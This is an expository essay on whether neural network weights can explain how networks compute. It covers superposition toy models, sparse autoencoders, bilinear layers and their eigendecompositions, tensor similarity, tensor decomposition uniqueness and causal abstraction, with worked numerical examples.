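# Whether a neural network's weights can explain how it works

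## What it means to explain a network from its weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm changes these a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a large body of examples. Since no person writes the resulting procedure, a network can be very good at a task without anyone knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Some researchers look for those algorithms in the weights. They either build networks whose weights they can analyse or read directly, or split the weights of an ordinary trained network into parts.

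Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that a researcher can record every weight and every intermediate value, and they attribute the difficulty of explaining a network to complexity rather than opacity. A printout of the weights is a complete and exact description of the network, but it is useless to a human reader. An explanation has to rewrite that description in a clearer form. There are endlessly many ways to do this, so the clarity of the result may come from how the network works or merely from the form chosen.

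### A network small enough to write down

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try out their method on a toy network that Elhage and colleagues devised in 2022. Its job is to give back its own input, and its formula is

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is a list of input numbers. The weight matrix W converts x into a shorter list, the transposed matrix Wᵀ converts that list back to the original length, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

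Consider a version with three inputs, two hidden units, and b set to zero. Input 1 feeds the hidden units with weights (1, 0), input 2 with weights (−0.5, 0.87), and input 3 with weights (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two places. Drawn on paper, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. When only input 1 is on, x is (1, 0, 0) and the hidden units take the values (1, 0). These intermediate values, which the network computes afresh for each input, are called activations. Expanding them gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. The network also reproduces inputs 2 and 3 correctly when each is on alone. When inputs 1 and 2 are on together, however, the arrows interfere, and the network returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

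The network stores three features in two dimensions, which works as long as the features rarely occur together. This is superposition, and it is the main reason why interpreting a network unit by unit gives poor results. Hidden unit 1, for example, responds to all three inputs, so no single meaning describes it well.

A representation is the way the activations encode information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three requirements for representation from Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network err by transplanting the pattern. The arrow for input 1 meets these requirements. If we give the network input 2 and overwrite the hidden units with (1, 0), its output indicates input 1.

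A circuit is a subset of the units and connections that is said to carry out one task. The circuit that returns input 1 consists of the connection from input 1 to hidden unit 1 and the connection from hidden unit 1 to output 1. Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing it at a neutral value, and seeing what changes. If hidden unit 2 is held at zero, the network still returns input 1 perfectly, but it returns input 2 as (0, 0.25, 0.25), so its output no longer distinguishes input 2 from input 3.

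### From activations to weights

The most popular recent tool, the sparse autoencoder, works on activations. It is a second model that learns to express a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Trained on the toy network's hidden units, with inputs arriving one at a time, a good autoencoder would find the three arrows, which would be a real discovery about what the network encodes. But if we then set the return weights to zero, the hidden activations and the dictionary would stay exactly the same, while the network would return nothing. The activations the autoencoder learns from don't show what later weights do with a feature.

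*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that help explain the statistics of the activations but may not be the features the model uses in its computations. In the comments, a defender of the post concedes that this argument is not conclusive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the dataset used to produce the activations.

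Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random noise. Another language model then wrote a description of each of 100 features per autoencoder and used it to predict which words in a text would activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A control in which each word received a new random code every time it appeared scored near chance. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text is sparse and structured, and that even a random network passes this structure on.

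Trained networks did score clearly better in the smallest models, and only their features became less tied to single words in the deeper layers. So autoencoders do pick up something that the network has learned. But the experiment undermines the inference that if features are easy to interpret, the network computes with them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a different weakness. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, changing only the random starting point between runs. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. Some autoencoder designs were more stable than others, but they conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary of features is a practical way to divide up the activations and should not be taken as a list of the features the model truly uses.

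A transcoder gets closer to the computation because it learns to imitate what a layer does instead of redescribing the layer's activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) objects that a transcoder does this with a different architecture. It is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and can carry out computations that the original architecture could not, so it may learn a different internal structure. The paper also argues that explaining a network in terms of a different architecture makes it hard to edit the network's weights with predictable results, or to predict what the network will do on data unlike the data studied.

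These are good reasons to look at the weights, but they do not show that doing so will succeed. The simplest weight-based account describes the network neuron by neuron. It is perfectly accurate, but Braun and colleagues reject it as needlessly long and built from parts with several unrelated roles. A weight-based explanation can also still depend on data. Parameter decomposition, the family of methods that Braun and colleagues began, splits a trained network's weights into learned components and tests how few of them are enough on each input, so someone has to choose the inputs first.

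### Three senses of "interpretable by construction"

One can try to build a readable network instead of analyzing a finished one. "Interpretable by construction" covers at least three ways of doing this, each with different intended benefits.

In one sense of the phrase, the designer builds the concepts into the network. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) uses it this way for concept bottlenecks and prototype networks, among others. A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds must first estimate properties with human names, such as wing colour, and then work out the species from those estimates alone. But the part that estimates wing colour from pixels may be as opaque as any other network. Compiled programs go further, because a person writes an algorithm and a compiler turns it into weights, so the whole mechanism is known.

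Elsewhere the phrase refers to the mathematical form of the weights. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them element by element. It has no other nonlinearity, so it can be analyzed exactly with algebra. The resulting terms may not mean anything to a person.

Other researchers train networks so that their weights are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, a version of the architecture behind most language models, training keeps almost all the weights at zero, leaving few connections to trace. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends sparsity for many kinds of data on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

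An older debate about simpler models helps sort out these promises. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for instance by proving that it converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions, and describes inherently interpretable models as very varied.

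In these terms, weight sparsity aims at simulatability, at least for small pieces of a network, while built-in concepts aim at decomposability. Exact algebra does not quite fit Lipton's list, since a decomposition can be exact without any of its parts being intuitive. Lipton also warns against trusting weights that seem intuitive. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so it can't be interpreted on its own. If this can happen in a linear model, we should be at least as suspicious of a single readable connection in a deep network. Lipton generally advises fixing a specific definition of interpretability before claiming that a model has it.

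Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. She argues that a completely faithful explanation of a black box would equal the black box, so nobody would need the original. This is persuasive for the models she has in mind, such as one that predicts reoffending with three rules about age and past crimes, which anyone can read without further work. Applied to a large network, however, the argument makes a printout of the weights a completely faithful explanation, even though it doesn't help anyone understand the network. To make a million weights understandable, somebody has to select, group and name them, and each of those steps can make the account less faithful to the computation.

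### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In philosophy of science, *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which draws examples from neurobiology and other fields, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) refers to the position of Carl Craver, William Bechtel, Stuart Glennan and others as the new mechanistic philosophy. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka apply a closely related definition, by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, to neural networks. The mechanism of a network's behaviour is then the parts, activities and organisation that together produce it, so explaining the behaviour takes more than a list of parts or a description of inputs and outputs.

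This does not yet provide a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions: an explanation should be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that picks words from the network's probabilities. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations by correlation (ice cream sales go up with the temperature), by purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) and by general law. For example, "Hidden unit 1 is active whenever input 1 is on" is only a correlation, whereas "Input 1 sets hidden unit 1 to 1,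 the return weights turn this into (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU removes the last two numbers" is a causal chain. An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could contradict it. Anyone can test this causal chain by measuring the hidden unit or switching it off.

Explanations drawn from weights have the most trouble meeting the condition that an explanation be ontic, meaning that it consists of things that really exist rather than fictions useful for prediction. The weights certainly exist, but it is much less obvious that the parts into which researchers divide them do. Researchers who divide weights this way acknowledge the doubt. Braun and colleagues write of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

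Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. How close the match must be depends partly on what the person asking wants to do. Certifying a critical system, for example, requires more precision than roughly steering a chatbot.

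### Three claims an explanation can make

Researchers who explain a network as a set of parts may be making any of three claims. Parameter faithfulness means that the parts add up to the original weights. Output match means that the parts the explanation keeps reproduce the network's outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness, the claim most readers care about, means that the explanation describes the computation the unmodified network performs, so the parts it names are the ones that cause that network's outputs.

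Parameter faithfulness is very easy to achieve. Any matrix of arbitrary numbers the same size as W can be the first part, and W minus that matrix can be the second. The two parts sum exactly to the toy network's weights but explain nothing about how it works.

Matching a model's outputs is harder, but it can also mislead. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations, and a good fit between the two sets of predictions could not show whether it does.

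The toy network shows the same thing without statistics. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle may change every weight, and the hidden activations change too. But the output stays the same for every input, because WᵀW depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. As Braun and colleagues observe, different parameters may produce the same behaviour, so matching a network's behaviour is not enough to identify its parameters.

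Bushnaq and colleagues show that an explanation needs more than parameter faithfulness and output match, because one recipe achieves both for any network. For each training example, one invents a small set of weights that gives the right output on that example and declares it the only part in use there. One then adds a leftover part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and declares it never in use. The parts sum to the original weights, and the part in use on each example reproduces the output. But the result is only a lookup table of the training data, and its entries can be invented without looking inside the network.

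Applied to the toy network, the recipe can produce correct outputs but a wrong account of how the network computes them. The training examples are the three inputs, one at a time. We can invent three parts, each of which only connects its own input to hidden unit 2 with weight 1, and let the leftover part make up the difference from W. On input 1, the part for that input produces hidden values (0, 1) and the correct output, (1, 0, 0). The other two inputs work the same way. In this account, every signal travels through hidden unit 2 and hidden unit 1 is idle. But in the real network, input 1 leaves hidden unit 2 at exactly zero and travels through hidden unit 1 alone. Ablating unit 1 wipes out the output for input 1, and ablating unit 2 has no effect on it.

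A more sensible division has one part for each of the three arrows. As with the lookup table, the parts sum to W, and the part for input 1 returns input 1 on its own. The two divisions differ when the parts that are supposedly not in use stay in. With input 1 on, adding the other two arrows at full or half strength contributes only negative numbers, which ReLU removes, so the output is still (1, 0, 0). Adding the lookup table's part for input 2 changes the output to (1, 1, 0).

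## An exact rewriting of the weights and what it proves

Telling the two divisions of the toy network apart required trial inputs. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the effect of adding a part depends on which numbers are negative at the time. A bilinear layer has no such cutoff, so the same algebraic formula describes it for every input. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make bilinear networks easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues took up the suggestion in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer that processes each position in a text separately.

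### From two weight matrices to a sum of squares

The MLPs of most current language models are gated linear units. Such a layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, passes one of the two results through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the resulting lists element by element. In symbols this is (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx). A third matrix then mixes these products into the layer's outputs. A bilinear layer simply leaves out σ:

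g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Each hidden unit has a row w in W and a row u in V. The unit's value is (w·x)(u·x), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which the pair xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient wᵢuⱼ. These coefficients form a square table, the unit's interaction matrix wuᵀ, and the unit's value is xᵀ(wuᵀ)x.

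Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of hidden units, and so is the output along any direction in the output space, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. Adding up the units' interaction matrices with the same weights gives one interaction matrix Q for that direction, and the output along it is xᵀQx. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one entry for each output and each pair of inputs. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no such tensor exists for a layer with a nonlinear activation.

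Part of Q is redundant. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of the entries for (1, 2) and (2, 1) affects the output, and one can replace both entries by their average. What this throws away is an antisymmetric matrix, whose entry for (2, 1) is minus its entry for (1, 2), so its contributions cancel on every input. The remaining symmetric matrix has a convenient property, the spectral theorem. It equals a sum of terms λvvᵀ, where the directions v (the eigenvectors) have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the numbers λ (the eigenvalues) are real. The output is therefore

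xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how far the input points along only one eigenvector, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number, that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The equation holds for every input. Keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, gives the best approximation to Q with that many terms.

Pearce and colleagues first applied this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit left the accuracy within about 0.01 percent of the original. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and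 0.9. But when the network was trained without random noise added to the images, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge.

### Deeper networks, and what exactness costs

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper from the same project, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) decomposed deep networks by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it, and so on down to the input. The decomposition is exact, but the number of eigenvectors multiplies at every layer. A network 300 units wide has 300 per digit after one layer and 90,000 after two. The researchers doubt that the method will be useful for very large models.

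*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for analysing the stack as a whole. The paper's network, called a χ-net, consists of bilinear layers and an extra input fixed at 1, which lets it use single inputs as well as products. Each layer doubles the highest polynomial degree the network can compute, so three layers can reach degree eight. The algorithm first works up from the input, rewriting each layer in terms of perpendicular directions of equal length and moving what is left over into the next layer. It then works back down, ranking the dimensions between each pair of layers by their contribution to the whole network and cutting the least important.

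They tried this on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs, and could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without any loss of accuracy. Analyzing one layer at a time would have missed this, because it gave an effective number of dimensions between layers of 83 to 229, whereas analyzing the whole network gave 2 to 13. The first two layers were almost linear, because most of their weight lay on products with the constant 1.

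Transformers also contain attention layers, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions. A function called softmax normally turns the raw strengths of these links into positive weights that sum to 1. Softmax is not a polynomial, so bilinear attention replaces it with the product of two sets of raw strengths. A transformer with both replacements is called a tensor transformer, and the algebra applies to almost all of it.

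As of 2026, networks that can be rewritten this way seem to perform slightly worse than standard ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The χ-net paper's abstract reports equal accuracy, but in the paper's own comparison χ-nets scored between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth. Pearce and colleagues compared the bilinear version with SwiGLU, the most common gated unit, in a language model of about 30 million parameters. They measured loss, the error in predicting the next word. SwiGLU reached the bilinear version's final loss with 6 percent less training data, but with equal training time the two performed equally well. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models of about 500 million parameters and found that the full tensor version needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of that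 difference came from the attention layers. But the tensor versions did much worse in smaller models, and the comparison doesn't account for softmax attention running faster on existing software. Riggs estimates that the true figure is anywhere from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better.

None of these experiments comes near the scale of a frontier model. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, deployed language models still use gated units with a nonlinearity by default, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Converting a trained model may be a shortcut. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and after further training its loss was about 0.05 above that of an unconverted copy. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) instead adds a new nonlinearity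 meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the eigenvectors readable.

### Two networks with the same tensor

Two tiny networks suggest that the tensor would not explain how a model works, even if the performance gap closed and every model were bilinear.

Network A has one hidden unit, which computes x₁x₂. Network B has two hidden units, which compute ((x₁ + x₂)/2)² and ((x₁ − x₂)/2)², and it subtracts the second from the first. Both are bilinear layers, since a square is the product of a linear function with itself. If we multiply out B's brackets, the squares of x₁ and x₂ cancel and x₁x₂ remains, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

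On the input (3, 1), A and B both output 3. A's only unit takes the value 3, while B's two units take the values 4 and 1. If we remove B's second unit, B outputs 4. Nothing we could remove from A has that effect, because removing its only unit makes it output 0.

The eigendecomposition cannot register this difference. A's interaction matrix has a single 1, in the row for x₁ and the column for x₂. Making it symmetric gives two entries of ½. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. Written out, the decomposition is

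x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²,

and the two terms are exactly B's two units. So the eigendecomposition of A describes B. Someone who took it for A's mechanism would report that A forms a sum and a difference, squares both and subtracts. A does none of these things.

The tensor therefore determines what function the network computes, but not how the network computes it. An exact rewriting guarantees output match on all possible inputs, which is far more than a test on data can guarantee, but it does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. It does not even preserve the original parameters, because many different pairs of matrices W and V give the same tensor.

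### What tensor similarity certifies

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, May 2026) introduces tensor similarity, which uses this property to compare two networks from their weights alone. The method makes both tensors symmetric, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two tensors, as in the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A and B score 0.71 before symmetrisation and 1 afterwards, because their tables become identical.

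The central theorem is that the score is 1 exactly when one network's function equals the other's multiplied by a positive number. The proof combines the standard facts that every polynomial of a given degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor and that the cosine between two tensors is 1 only if they point in the same direction.

A refined version of the score weights the entries so that the result before division equals the average product of the two networks' outputs, over inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution. This average can be calculated without running either network. For two symmetric matrices, it is twice the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, plus the product of their traces (the sums of their diagonal entries). For A and B that gives 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, which is the average of (x₁x₂)² over such inputs.

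This is useful because a comparison on test data doesn't cover other inputs, which might trigger a backdoor. In one experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to recognize more and more digits, then trained it for a while without the digit 9, and then added 9s back. The part of the tensor for the output "9" changed sharply when 9s were removed from the training data and recovered when they were added back. After the training without 9s, this part resembled the same part in versions of the network that had never been trained on 9s. A comparison of the raw weights showed this much more faintly.

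The paper also makes a stronger claim for its metric, describing it as "formally verifying whether two sub-networks execute identical internal logic". Networks A and B are a counterexample if "internal logic" involves the hidden units, because their similarity is 1 but removing a single unit reveals a difference between them. If "internal logic" means only the function from inputs to outputs, the claim repeats the theorem, which still allows the two functions to differ by a positive factor. For example, if softmax turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, doubling every output before softmax leaves the similarity at 1 but makes the classifier more confident.

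In deep networks, a similarity score of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to a factor, but a low score no longer proves that they differ. This is because full symmetrisation would mean writing out the tensor of the whole network, which is usually far too large, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise one layer at a time. For example, suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in its second. Both return x₁²x₂², but their similarity is 0 under layer-by-layer symmetrisation with the plain inner product.

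The score also counts behaviour that may never matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. For the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10 and so almost never the answer, the correlation was 0.61. Many of the weights in those networks had no influence on the result but were still included in the score.

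### Are the hidden units arbitrary?

A serious reply to the example of A and B is that hidden units are a matter of notation. Listing them in a different order, or doubling a unit's row in W and halving its row in V, changes nothing of interest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accordingly require that a good measure of similarity ignore whether one neuron implements a mechanism or many neurons share it. *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, a set of notes on the statistics of the problem, groups all weight settings that compute the same function into one class, and behaviour alone cannot narrow the weights down further. On this view, A and B are like two coordinate systems for the same map, so a description that distinguishes them includes an arbitrary detail of notation.

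The reply is right about reordering and rescaling, since removing a given unit has the same effect after either change as before. But going from A to B changes what happens when a unit is removed. B's second unit is a part of the network that can be switched off, rather than part of a coordinate system the analyst uses to describe it.

So whether the invariant description is the right one depends on what it is for. The difference between A and B doesn't matter for predicting outputs, but it does for pruning units, editing a weight or monitoring a hidden activation. The field has no agreed definition that settles the question in general. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study when two models share an interpretation, and remark that there is no precise notion of a valid one.

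### When a decomposition is unique

Perhaps the only trouble with A and B is that x₁x₂ can be split up in too many ways. Besides B's version, for example, it equals ((2x₁ + x₂/2)/2)² − ((2x₁ − x₂/2)/2)². On (3, 1) these two units take the values 10.5625 and 7.5625, and the difference is again 3. The eigendecomposition gives B's version because the method requires perpendicular directions, a requirement with no basis in A. Which version meets that requirement also depends on the units of measurement. If we chose units that doubled the numbers for x₁ and halved those for x₂, the second version would be the one with perpendicular directions.

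*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) states that a matrix has a unique decomposition into simple terms only if it consists of a single such term, or if one adds a strong condition such as perpendicularity. Tensor decompositions can be unique under weaker conditions. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit contributes one simple term, built from three lists of numbers: its row w, its row u, and its output weights. Mathematicians call a sum of such terms a CP decomposition.

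In the 1970s Joseph Kruskal found a condition under which a tensor has only one such decomposition. Collect the w lists of all R units as the columns of a matrix. The Kruskal rank of that matrix is the largest number k such that every choice of k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the choice is a combination of the others. Do the same for the u lists and the output lists. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) gives the condition as

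k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2R + 2.

If it holds, the decomposition into R terms is unique, except for the order of the terms and the scale of the lists within each term.

Network B has two units, so the sum would have to reach 6. Its input directions give two ranks of 2, but its single output gives a third rank of 1, so the sum is 5. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) adds that uniqueness requires a rank of at least 2 in all three places, so a decomposition of a single output into several terms is never unique without an extra rule.

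If B is given a second output that returns its first unit, ((x₁ + x₂)/2)², unchanged, the units' output lists become (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which are independent, and the sum is 6. The tensor then has exactly one decomposition into two terms, which are B's units. This uniqueness alone does not show that the decomposition is the network's mechanism.

But another network, C, has one hidden unit for each output. The first computes x₁x₂ and the second ((x₁ + x₂)/2)². C gives the same two outputs as the extended B on every input, and its symmetrised tensor is the same. The unique decomposition therefore contains the term ((x₁ − x₂)/2)², although no unit in C computes it. On (3, 1) both networks return (3, 4), but removing one unit from C gives (0, 4) or (3, 0), while removing one from B gives (−1, 0) or (4, 4). The theorem still holds, but the decomposition is unique only for the symmetrised tensor,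 and symmetrising removes the difference between a unit that multiplies two different functions and a pair of units that each square one function.

Uniqueness means only that the chosen form of description has one solution. To find out whether the network contains the parts in that solution, we have to examine the network.

Kruskal's condition also fails in layers of realistic shape. The small language model that Pearce and colleagues trained has 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units per layer. The three ranks can add up to at most 1,536, but the condition requires at least 4,098. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the decomposition is unique. It may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out.

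Stacking layers adds a further ambiguity, because one can insert a matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring tensors without changing the whole. Physicists call this gauge freedom. In *Position*, Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) discuss it for weight matrices split into chains of smaller tensors, where it allows several equivalent descriptions of one layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reply that in their own networks it matters only when one analyses individual layers, and that the architecture largely removes it by fixing the coordinates in which layers pass information to each other.

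### Where the data comes back in

An eigendecomposition starts from an output direction. A digit classifier has ten, one for each digit. In a one-layer language model, the direction can be the one for a particular next word, and Pearce and colleagues tried this with "swim" in a model trained on children's stories. One eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals. The strongest positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to people putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". An eigenvector can therefore have two meanings even when the output direction has a clear one.

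The middle layers of a deep model have no labelled outputs, but one can extract the directions that carry the most weight in the tensor without using any data. In the digit classifier, the first direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line from digits with a strong horizontal one. For language models, Pearce and colleagues instead took their directions from sparse autoencoders. Computing the eigenvectors from a direction is exact, but the direction depends on the autoencoder's dataset, which the paper lists as a limitation.

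Their main example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on the same kind of stories. An output feature in layer 4 becomes active after words like "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". They call it the not-good feature because it reverses a negative sentiment after a negation. Its strongest interactions pair input features for negative sentiment with input features for negation. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both, like a logical AND.

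The matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. This is the same pattern as in Network A, with sentiment and negation in place of x₁ and x₂. A negative-sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation shifts the balance towards the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. This describes the sum correctly, but the same numbers fit both "the layer multiplies sentiment by negation" and "the layer subtracts one square from another", and the layer's hidden units may do neither cleanly.

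With only these two eigenvectors, the predicted activation correlated at 0.66 with the real one, and at 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Squaring these correlations shows that the approximation captures roughly 44 and 58 percent of the variation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit, and the evidence comes from correlation rather than ablation.

A broader survey of three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, makes it unlikely that the circuit was a fluke. When the output features were active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation with them of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. If this holds in general, the interactions behind a strongly active feature are far simpler than the size of the layer suggests.

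It is less clear whether the simplicity belongs to the layer or to the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 with the shortest training to 0.59 with the longest, while the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality barely changed and the layer's weights stayed the same. A hopeful interpretation is that longer training brings the autoencoder closer to directions that the layer really uses. But someone who had stopped at the first autoencoder would have concluded, from the same weights and the same exact algebra, that the layer had little simple structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, builds the autoencoder itself from bilinear maps.

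## Formal criteria for a faithful causal account, and their limits

Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently to an intervention, such as removing a hidden unit. Causal abstraction therefore uses interventions to judge whether a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network. The algorithm passes if interventions on its steps have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

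### One matched intervention

Psychologists give children and animals a task called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. An obvious algorithm computes P, which is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they don't, and Q, which is the same for the other two. The answer R is 1 if P equals Q and 0 otherwise.

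Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small ReLU network for this task. In a slightly adapted version, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and the first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let a = h₁ + h₂, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and let b = h₃ + h₄. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU again. It returns 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise.

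Comparing the network with the algorithm requires an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network to steps of the algorithm and translates their values. Here h₁ and h₂ together stand for P, which is 1 when h₁ = h₂. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ together stand for Q, which is 1 when h₃ = h₄. An output of 0 stands for R = 1. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm has P = 1, Q = 0 and R = 0. The network's first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and its output is 0.01, which also means R = 0. We then run the network on another input whose first pair differs, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and write these two values into the first run. The first layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), a and b are both 1, and the output drops to 0. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets P to 0. Since Q is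 already 0, R becomes 1, which agrees with the network.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score an alignment by the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree (interchange-intervention accuracy). If τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions, a perfect match means that

τ(network under intervention i) = algorithm under intervention ω(i)

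for every intervention i that the map covers. The equality network passes.

This criterion is much stricter than requiring only that outputs match, because an account fails if the units it names don't affect the output as it predicts. But it doesn't determine how detailed the account must be. An algorithm that computes P and then does the rest of the computation in one step is also a causal abstraction of this network.

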